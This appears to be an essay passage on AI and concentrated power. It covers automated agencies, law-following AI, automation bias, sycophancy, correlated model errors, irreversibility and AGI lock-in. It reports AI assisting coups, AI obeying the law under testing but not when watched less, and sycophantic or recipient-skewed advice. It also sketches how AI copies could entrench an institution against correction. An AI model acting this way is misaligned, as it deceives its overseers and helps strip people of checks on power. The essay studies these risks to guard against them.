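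More than half of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. So nonplus expects checks between institutions to keep working in many cases. A head of government who replaces subordinates with AI faces fewer such outside checks than a company does.

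### How much is there to lose?

Today's AI systems do only part of the work of an agency or an army. People still visit households, repair equipment and handle unexpected cases, so a ruler still needs their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues don't claim that AI-enabled coups are possible today, and this dependence on people is a strong argument against that claim, but it doesn't show that partial automation is harmless.

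In the earlier count for the benefits agency, the rule took effect in a region if the manager introduced it and it governed slightly more than half the files. Suppose software now decides 60% of the files in every region. The agency still needs 160 of its 400 caseworkers, but the rule takes effect even if all of them refuse. The minimal coalition falls from 135 people to nine. The remaining caseworkers can still protect their own claimants but can no longer stop the policy together. An army may be different. A few hundred soldiers in the right place can sometimes block a coup, so it matters a lot which soldiers the machines replace.

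Another objection is that officials often obey unlawful orders anyway. In *Ordinary Men*, Christopher Browning (1992) studied a German police battalion that murdered about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. The commander offered to excuse men who did not feel able to take part. Of almost 500 men, only about a dozen accepted at first, although more dropped out once the shooting had begun. If so few people refuse to take part in mass murder, the objection goes, we should not expect many caseworkers to refuse an unlawful instruction about housing benefit.

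Most people probably won't refuse a harmful order, but the few who do can lead others to refuse. Stanley Milgram's *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965) describes an experiment in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger. Alone with the experimenter, 26 of 40 went to the highest voltage. When two other people in the room, who were secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue, only four of 40 went that far. The result may not carry over from a laboratory to a government office, but it suggests that a leader who replaces the two most stubborn people in a department with AI may also avoid opposition from colleagues who would have followed their example.

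We also can't measure the value of refusal by counting how often people obey, because leaders may avoid giving orders they expect their staff to reject. For example, a director who believes her lawyers would go to the press may never ask them to hold back payments for political reasons. Aghion and Tirole made the same point about subordinates who never propose what the boss would turn down.

If I were defending automation, I would take most seriously the third objection, that discretion is itself a form of power over people and that officials abuse it.

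Lipsky's overworked officials save time by making people wait, favouring the clients who are easiest to help and relying on stereotypes. In the American South, local registrars used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Central control protected people from these local officials when the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests in much of the region and allowed federal examiners to register voters instead. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens who were registered rose from about 7% to about 60% within roughly two years.

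Software that treats equal cases equally could do similar good in a welfare agency. But an agency can remove its staff's power to treat claimants differently without removing their power to refuse or expose an unlawful order. It could automate routine decisions and still keep people who see its instructions and can object to them. When it dismisses those people to save money, or for the political reasons that critics see behind recent staff cuts in US agencies, it removes both powers.

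### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI takes over the work of subordinates who might have refused an order, perhaps it should be able to refuse as well. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws. They define agents as systems that carry out tasks on a computer as competently as human experts. Such an agent would serve its user only within the law, unlike what they call an "AI henchman", which breaks the law when its user wants it to. Earlier proposals often required programmers to translate a few legal rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think modern language models can work from the text of the law.

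Under one proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the full rights of legal persons. The case for this is especially strong in government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a government entrusts agents with its powers, it must verify that they will obey the law even when someone tells them not to.

In the benefits agency, a payment system that follows the law would reject the order to hold back payments in opposition regions. It would carry out the original cut to housing benefit, which is lawful even if it is harsh for a particular family. The system would therefore replace the lawyer's refusal but not the caseworker's leniency. Richardson's resignation drew outside attention to the order he had rejected, but the system might reject an order without anyone outside the agency learning of it. Davidson and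 colleagues describe a similar gap in a scenario where a company trains its AI to follow any legal instruction, and the AI then helps with unethical steps that later make a coup possible.

Developers also may not be able to make such obedience reliable. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds legal precedents for entities that have duties without full personhood, but doubts that current training methods can make compliance last. An agent might follow the law during testing and break it when supervision is weaker. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step", and the later *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describe the technology as "plausibly desirable".

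Even if an AI system is perfectly reliable, someone has to decide what it should refuse to do. A director who can edit the system's instructions can remove the limits on their own power. If the developer decides, a private company gains some authority over the government, much as Northpointe's chief executive could influence bail decisions. Governments may not accept this, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models shows. Courts have a better claim to decide what the law means, but they usually rule after the event, and the system has to decide before it acts.

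The hardest cases are those where the law is in dispute. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. The system may also know much less about the situation than a human official would, and a leader could give it false information, for example that a court has already approved the order. Human officials make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones, and a leader can't be sure in advance how many will obey. Ten thousand copies of one model are likely to reach the same conclusion, so a single misreading of the law could make all of them obey an unlawful order or refuse a lawful one. A mistake that many reviewers make because they share a source is called a correlated error. Davidson and colleagues recommend that militaries buy AI systems from several providers, which would help as long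 as the providers' models don't all misread the law in the same way.

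## Do decision-makers still judge for themselves when AI advises them?

So far the director of the benefits agency has known what she wants and used AI to get it. She will probably also ask it whether to cut the housing benefit at all, which households to exempt and how good the evidence is. She keeps formal authority whatever it advises, but real authority only if she would notice bad advice and reject it.

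If she wouldn't, real authority passes to whoever configured the system, as with the drafting tool. It could also pass to nobody, if the advice is bad because of an accident in how the developer trained the model.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how much a chatbot's mistakes mislead people whose work is similar to that of the agency's caseworkers. The 125 participants worked for nonprofits in Los Angeles, helping clients apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct.

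Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly, while those given chatbot suggestions that were at least 96% accurate answered 76% correctly. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the easy questions, which caseworkers without a chatbot answered best. Many of the people who followed these wrong suggestions would probably have found the right answer by themselves.

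The chatbot also, in effect, made decisions for caseworkers when it was right. On hard questions, caseworkers alone scored 22%, and those with a chatbot that was always correct scored 65%. Much of this gain, which benefits clients, must come from caseworkers adopting answers they could not have worked out themselves.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were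 82.3% and 45.5%.

Other professionals followed wrong AI advice much less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a tissue sample contained more than 25% tumour cells, and then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a mistaken one after right advice in 29. Under time pressure, they abandoned correct judgements about as often, but the resulting errors were larger.

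Research on the military suggests the same. In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants could change their answer after hearing from an AI or a human analyst. How readily they followed wrong advice depended on how much they knew about AI, and people who knew a little seemed to follow it more readily than people who knew a lot. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong and participants could have seen this from the picture, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

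It is unclear how much of this difference comes from military training. The cadets were already better at recognising aircraft, although the estimate adjusts for this. They also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. And they were students filling in a survey, under much less pressure than officers in a war.

The contrast between these studies may be partly due to when people saw the AI's answer. The cadets and tissue experts had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The caseworkers and radiologists saw the AI's suggestion together with the question, so some of them may never have formed their own view. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

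Participants' motivation matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers with no stake in their tasks, and that the effect was much weaker or absent when experts worked in their own field. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reported three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert.

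But even experts have little time for some of their decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants in an experiment with 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. However good her judgement is, a director who has to approve forty proposals in one morning is in a worse position to catch an AI's mistakes than a tissue expert with one slide.

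### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them even when this makes its answers less accurate. A director who gets sycophantic advice keeps her real authority, because she does what she already wanted to do. But she loses a second opinion, and may not notice because she thinks the AI has given her one.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how this affects decisions. In it, 1,500 people made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the choice with a chatbot, while others decided without one.

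The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet the conversations moved people away from their leanings, and shrank by 0.22 standard deviations the gap between people who had leaned opposite ways. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, the gap shrank less, but it was still no larger than among people who had no chat.

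Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even flattering advice contains facts and objections the user had not considered. In tasks with a right answer, the normal chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. Confidence rose by 0.12 in tasks that depend on the user's own preferences, where nobody can check whether the choices improved.

Studies of personal conflicts give more reason to worry. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI were 10% less willing to repair it than people who had talked to a non-sycophantic one. When people only imagined the conversation, the difference was 28%. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that we can't tell from this comparison whether talking to a sycophantic AI is worse than talking to no AI.

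It is hard to say which result applies to a minister. A typical participant had thought about the task for a few minutes, so almost any conversation would have brought up something new. A minister who has argued for a policy for ten years has heard most of the objections, so she may learn less from the chatbot but still enjoy its agreement.

Sycophancy could also change whom the director asks for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people took part in a three-week study, most of them by discussing personal topics with an AI. Participants generally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one, mainly because they felt that the AI understood them. The effect is small, and people may choose advisers differently in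 a government department. If something similar happens at work, the director will gradually consult less with her head of policy, who used to tell her what she didn't want to hear.

### Agenda control

Advice can be accurate and free of flattery and still steer the director, because it determines which options she considers. Suppose there are ten workable versions of the housing benefit rule, and the operations official ranks them in the opposite order to the director. The drafting tool shows her three versions, and she picks the one she likes most. If the tool selects the three at random, her pick is on average somewhere between her second and third choice (11/4 = 2.75). If it selects the official's three favourites, the best she can get is her eighth choice. The director and the official will seldom disagree so completely, and the loss is smaller when they partly agree.

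Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that this influence starts before anyone lists the options. Once an agency measures need by predicted cost, for example, a household whose problems cost little no longer looks needy, and nobody will propose a rule to help it. Ji's argument is conceptual and does not include an experiment.

An experiment found that AI can shift people's opinions without arguing with them. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. An official who uses such a tool to draft a briefing may come to hold the view it suggested,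 and then defend it to the director as his own.

Finding out whether this happens in governments requires knowing what ministers and officials ask chatbots. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy organisation, tried to learn this through freedom-of-information requests but found out very little, as it reported in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (April 2026). The magazine New Scientist had earlier obtained seven questions that the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT. He had asked, for example, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. When others requested longer lists of prompts, the government rejected the requests as "vexatious".

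AlgorithmWatch asked the German government for the chatbot prompts of the chancellor, the digital minister and the research minister. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official role. The research ministry gave a similar denial, and the chancellery did not answer by the deadline. Yet Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with a chatbot. He said he asks it to order his ideas and add two or three more, thinks about the result, and usually repeats this four or five times.

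The ministry's reply may be legally correct if Wildberger uses a private account or does not count this as official work. Freedom-of-information law would then fail to cover the most important use, because a minister's thoughts about policy shape what his ministry does, whichever account he uses. He also describes setting the topic and revising the result several times, which looks more like using an assistant than obeying one. He is most likely to give up some control of the agenda through the extra ideas.

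AlgorithmWatch also tested how language models respond to the kind of prompt an official might write. In one test, a model had to answer two emails asking which position on AI regulation the evidence supported. One was from the office of a centre-left politician and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor. The model's reply to the centre-left office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and its reply to Merz's office was that the evidence favoured caution. Both replies gave medium confidence.

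AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the model may have responded to the opinions in the emails instead of the names. The two emails expressed opposite worries about regulation, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. In a cleaner test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic research institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. A human reader might well have rated the argument higher when it came from the foundation, since an argument that persuades its natural opponents may be a strong one.

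These tests show that a detail in the prompt can change a model's account of the evidence. AlgorithmWatch doesn't claim to know how often this happens, and in some of its tests changing such details made no difference. The tests also can't show that any minister decided differently as a result. Still, guidance for officials often recommends telling the chatbot who the briefing is for. If staff follow it, a minister could receive sycophantic advice without using a chatbot herself.

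### Correlated error

A cautious director might ask several people to review a proposal. If the reviewers all consult the same model, they may make the same mistake, and using different models helps less than one might expect.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So an agency that replaces all its tools with the best available may get fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain will go unnoticed by every reviewer.

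Newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was only about as useful as two independent ones.

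Some of this agreement doesn't come from anything the models have in common, because a wrong answer can be so tempting that many people would choose it too. None of these figures show how often human experts make the same mistakes as each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) attempts to compare models with humans. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. But Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which makes some correlation inevitable. For example, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information.

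Correlated errors make a second chance less valuable to the people an institution decides about. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that is reasonable, because some applicants really are a poor fit. But a family's appeal against a benefits decision is similarly less likely to correct a mistake if the caseworker and the appeal officer both relied on AI.

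Spiro tested whether the models' errors reach human decisions by looking for signs that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had moved towards those errors after ChatGPT appeared. Spiro found none, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect. The forecasters were far more accurate than the models, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement. Officials who know less about a subject than the model does are more vulnerable to its errors.

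The director can't easily detect the problem from the advice itself. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether its advisers are all right or all wrong. Disagreement doesn't always help her either. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who received advice from three or five AIs mostly became more accurate, but those who saw five AIs split almost evenly did not.

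### When people ignore good advice

Decision-makers also often fail to use correct advice. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always right still answered 35% of the hard questions incorrectly, though they could have simply copied its answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

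Ignoring a machine can have terrible results. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably too high, because the trials seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. The public sample has 1,592 trials, about as many as we would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580). Participants who already agreed with the AI had no reason to change their answer, but the study would have counted them as rejecting the advice.

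AI can also improve human judgement by criticising it. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog et al., 2024) studied professional tennis umpires before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can overrule their calls. The umpires made fewer mistakes once the system could correct them, although they became more reluctant to call a ball out. They still had to judge every ball before the system did. A director could use a language model in the same way by writing down her decision and then asking the model for the best case against it.

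### Does a human in the loop help?

Many governments respond to these risks by requiring a person to review what an algorithm recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do more harm than good. Most of these policies assume that the reviewer can recognise a bad recommendation and will override it. Green concluded from earlier experiments that people generally can't do this reliably. They accept wrong recommendations, reject right ones, and sometimes add biases of their own.

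If that is true, the requirement gives the public little protection. But it makes the algorithm easier to adopt, because an agency can answer objections by saying that a human makes the final decision. It also shifts the blame. When a family wrongly loses its housing benefit, the agency can point to the caseworker who clicked "approve", even though the director and the operations official chose the system and gave him three minutes per file. Green therefore wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use the algorithm.

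The wording of more recent guidance supports his concern. AlgorithmWatch found that the UK government's AI Playbook tells officials to review AI output but assumes they can identify what the AI contributed. An official who skims a document and approves it would satisfy many such rules.

The experiments since 2022 don't support the stronger claim that people can't oversee AI. The tissue experts and the cadets both rejected most wrong advice. Both groups had the evidence and their own answer to compare with the AI's, while a caseworker who sees only a risk score and a button has neither. Green's argument is therefore strongest for automated mass decisions, where reviewers have the least time and know the least about each case. Legal requirements for such reviewers differ between countries.

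### Who gains real authority?

AI advice helps the director judge for herself when she can check it and decides what to ask. If a model explains the proposals well enough for her to find their flaws, she can overrule her policy team. But if she approves advice she can't check, from a tool the operations official configured, the advice replaces her judgment. She then depends on that official as she once depended on the policy team, which had several members who might have disagreed in front of her.

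It will often do both. In the earlier example, AI raised the share of proposals that the director understands from 20% to 80%. Suppose that for half of the added proposals, she has read a clear summary and feels well informed, but would not have noticed if the summary had been wrong. She then has real authority over 50% of proposals, up from 20%. The tool and whoever configured it have real authority over 30%, and the policy team's share still falls from 72% to 18%.

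In this example, the director and the official have both gained power at the expense of the policy team. She may not know which proposals she decided herself, and she can't tell from how confident she feels, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident even about choices nobody could check.

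## What makes a decision irreversible, and how should that change the way it is made?

An overconfident director will sometimes approve a bad rule. If the agency notices within a month and repays what it wrongly withheld, most households will recover. But if landlords have evicted some of them by then, the agency can't give them their homes back.

Every loss is permanent in one sense, because time only moves forward, as Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility*. A family that went hungry in March will always have gone hungry then, even if the money arrives in April. So it helps to judge a decision's irreversibility by how difficult or expensive it would be to undo.

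### Death, cost and entrenchment

Some effects are physically irreversible. Nobody can bring back a dead patient or an extinct species, even with unlimited money and universal agreement that the decision was wrong.

Other effects can be reversed, but only at great expense. Suppose the director dismisses the agency's 400 caseworkers and closes its regional offices. She could restore an old benefit rule in an afternoon, but to restore the offices she would have to recruit and train hundreds of people, who wouldn't know what the old caseworkers knew about their claimants. Reversal also becomes more expensive with time. After a month most of the dismissed staff might come back if she asked, but after two years most will have other jobs. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis describes a similar problem with equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet, which its owners can't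 easily convert if the fish disappear.

Entrenchment happens when a decision removes the people who could reverse it. Suppose a tribunal can strike down an agency's rules, and the agency's director persuades the government to abolish the tribunal. Reopening it would cost little, but the people who want it back no longer have the power to do it.

Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 is an extreme example. It let Hitler's government make laws without parliament and was set to expire after four years. By July the government had banned the other parties or pressured them into dissolving, so in 1937 a parliament without any opposition extended the act. It stayed in force until Germany lost the war in 1945.

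Entrenchment links irreversibility to concentrated power. Concentrated power makes entrenchment easier, because a leader who needs only one official's help can remove an auditor before anyone else has time to object. Entrenchment also concentrates power further, because the auditor can no longer stop the leader's next decision. Other irreversible harm doesn't prevent later correction in this way. For example, a hospital that kills a patient by mistake can still correct its other mistakes. But when a director abolishes the tribunal that can overturn her rules, all her rules become harder to reverse, including future ones.

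Who is in charge afterwards also matters more. A new government can't revive the dead. It can rebuild an agency if it finds the money, and it could reopen the tribunal in a week. A leader who wants to keep the tribunal closed therefore has a reason to stop a new government from taking office.

Entrenchment is sometimes useful. Constitutions, for example, make it hard for a temporary majority to abolish elections or basic rights. But the rules can usually still be changed through a process that no small group controls, such as a two-thirds vote.

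### The option value of waiting

An irreversible decision may be worth putting off until more is known. The benefit of doing so is called the option value of waiting. The idea goes back to two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who wait can still build the road if the city turns out to need it, but once they build it, they can't get the forest back if people turn out to value it more.

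Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out as a choice over two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone for the time being, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period she learns some fact θ that settles how valuable each use of the land will be. Write B₂(1, θ) for the later benefit of developed land and B₂(0, θ) for that of preserved land. The option value is then

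E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))] − max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)])

where E is the average over everything she might learn. The first term is what she gets if she learns θ and then chooses. The second is what she gets if she chooses by the averages, as generations of cost-benefit analysts did (Fisher includes himself). The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway. This doesn't depend on her disliking risk.

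Suppose the director is considering whether to dismiss all the caseworkers and let software decide every file. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is good enough, in which case the change is worth £100 million. Otherwise it loses £120 million, mostly through wrong decisions about claimants, and nobody can undo the damage. In millions of pounds, acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

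so an analysis based on averages would recommend it.

But another country's benefits agency has just started using the same software and will publish the results in a year. Waiting reduces the value by a tenth, because the savings start later, but the director will then know whether the software works and will go ahead only if it does. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 90 = 54.

Now suppose she can undo a mistake. She moves the caseworkers to other jobs in the agency, and if the software fails, she brings them back early enough to limit the total loss to 10. Acting now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, so waiting is no longer the better choice. This assumes she finds out about the failure in time, but institutions often find out too late.

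Or suppose the mistake is permanent but the other agency never publishes its results. If the director waits a year, she faces the same gamble with a tenth less at stake. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of 12, so she should act at once.

| | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake is permanent, waiting reveals the truth | 12 | 54 |
| Mistake costs 10 in total to undo, waiting reveals the truth | 56 | 54 |
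| Mistake is permanent, waiting teaches nothing | 12 | 10.8 |

Irreversibility therefore favours delay only when delay brings information. Fisher makes the same point about his model, and the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a separate condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a firm should invest only if it would lose more by waiting than the expected value of what it would learn. The director would lose 12 − 10.8 = 1.2 by waiting, and the information is worth 54 − 10.8 = 43.2. She should therefore wait even if there is only a 3% chance that the other agency publishes anything useful.

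Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applied this reasoning to firms. Suppose a factory costs £10 million and earns £1.2 million this year. From next year it will earn either £1.8 million or £0.6 million a year forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, its expected profit is 1.2 + 1.2/0.1 − 10 = £3.2 million, so the factory passes the usual test. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if earnings have gone up, for a profit of 1.8 + 1.8/0.1 − 10 = £9.8 million. There is a one in two chance of that, so the expected profit from waiting, discounted by one year, is about £4.5 million, and the firm does better to wait.

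Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the same as Arrow and Fisher's. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) shows that they measure slightly different things. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning, given that one waits, which is 43.2 for the director. Dixit and Pindyck's is her overall gain from being free to wait, which is 54 − 12 = 42. It is smaller because without that freedom she would have acted at once and avoided the cost of the delay.

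The argument for waiting has exceptions. The original results cover all-or-nothing choices, and the analysis is more complicated when the director can choose how many caseworkers to dismiss. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one year for benefits in another.

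### Learning by going slowly

Sometimes a decision-maker can learn only by acting. If no other country uses the software, the director can try it in one of her ten regions and wait for the result before deciding about the other nine. If the regions are the same size and similar enough for the result to apply to all of them, this is worth 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 54 = 49.8, almost as much as waiting for another country's results. Claimants in the trial region still face a 40% chance of permanent harm, which is a good reason to keep their caseworkers employed until the results are in.

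The old agency ran a trial like this without meaning to, because it had to train its staff region by region. The director would hear complaints from the first region before the last one had started. With a system that recalculates every payment overnight, a change reaches all ten regions before anyone has complained, unless the director chooses to introduce it gradually.

She may not want to. Suppose she gets credit for the full gain if the software works, but bears only 10 of the 120 loss if it doesn't, and claimants bear the rest. Acting now is then worth 56 to her and waiting 54, the same as if the mistake were reversible. So she acts, although acting is worth 12 to everyone together and waiting is worth 54. A regional manager who took three months to schedule the training might have protected claimants from this, whatever his reasons.

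### Harm that nothing can replace

Option value explains why it may be better to wait, but it doesn't cover everything people mean when they call a harm irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) contrasts option value with the idea, from environmental ethics, that some losses are different in kind from others. Suppose a developer wants to cut down an ancient forest and plant a larger one elsewhere. Everybody knows exactly what would be lost, so waiting has no option value. People may still refuse, because a new forest is not a substitute for that one. A family that has lived in the same house for thirty years may feel the same about an equally good flat in another town. The director's estimate of −120 leaves out this kind of loss unless somebody has told her about it.

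Sunstein also proposes two precautionary principles. Under one, regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an option to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The director could buy such an option by keeping the caseworkers on the payroll. Being able to undo the mistake raises the value of acting now from 12 to 56, so if she can't wait, the option is worth up to 44. If she can wait for the other country's results, it is worth only 2, because waiting already gives her 54.

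His other principle calls for special precautions against catastrophes. One reason is that people underestimate how much a very large loss matters when it is unlikely. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as bad in expectation as a thousand certain deaths, but people can easily treat it as no risk. The other reason is that sometimes nobody can estimate the probability, which makes the expected loss hard to calculate.

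### When doing nothing is irreversible

The main objection to this caution is that inaction can be irreversible too. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) makes this objection to stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation even without proof that an activity is likely to cause significant harm. He argues that every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids everything.

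In a pandemic, for example, waiting for better data can be the most dangerous option. If infections double every four days, they grow about elevenfold in two weeks. Closing schools also does lasting harm, because some children never catch up. But a government can reopen schools next week if the disease turns out to be mild, and it can't bring back people who died while it was waiting. This favours acting early, provided the government ends the restrictions when it no longer needs them.

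The same reasoning can support military action. Sunstein remarked that Dick Cheney, US vice-president under George W. Bush, seemed to endorse the environmentalists' precautionary principle when he talked about terrorism, according to a newspaper column quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The argument is that a government shouldn't wait until it is sure if an attack would be catastrophic.

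However, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was also irreversible, and waiting would probably have been informative. The US government justified the war mainly by claiming that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were a danger. United Nations inspectors were already in the country looking for them, and their head had said he needed months, not years. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles.

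Inaction can be dangerous, but whether that justifies acting now depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose that while the director waits for the other country's results, there is some probability p of a separate loss of 120. Waiting is then worth 54 − 120p, which is more than the 12 from acting now as long as p is below 35%. A leader who wants to act can claim that the risk is higher than that. If she controls the intelligence or the models that produce the estimate, nobody else may be able to tell whether she is right. In some decisions, such as how to respond to a reported nuclear launch, there may be only minutes to check.

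### Political lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that future institutions could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, whereas Nazi Germany's entrenched government lasted twelve years. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They call a feature of the long-run future locked in once far fewer outcomes for it are still likely than before.

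The argument starts from what made past governments unstable. Foreign armies defeated them. Leaders aged and died, and their successors had other ideas. New technologies such as the printing press helped new beliefs spread. Soldiers and police joined rebellions or let them happen. An institution that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies. If AI systems did its work, it would not depend on ageing leaders or on soldiers who might change sides. It could also build so many loyal AI systems that no new technology would let a weaker group overtake it.

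Such an institution would still have to keep its goals from changing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing them in AI minds that can interpret them in new situations, with many copies in different places. A majority vote among the copies makes random errors much rarer. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong about something, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Finnveden and colleagues also propose similar votes among AI systems to correct changes in values, and resetting systems to an earlier state.

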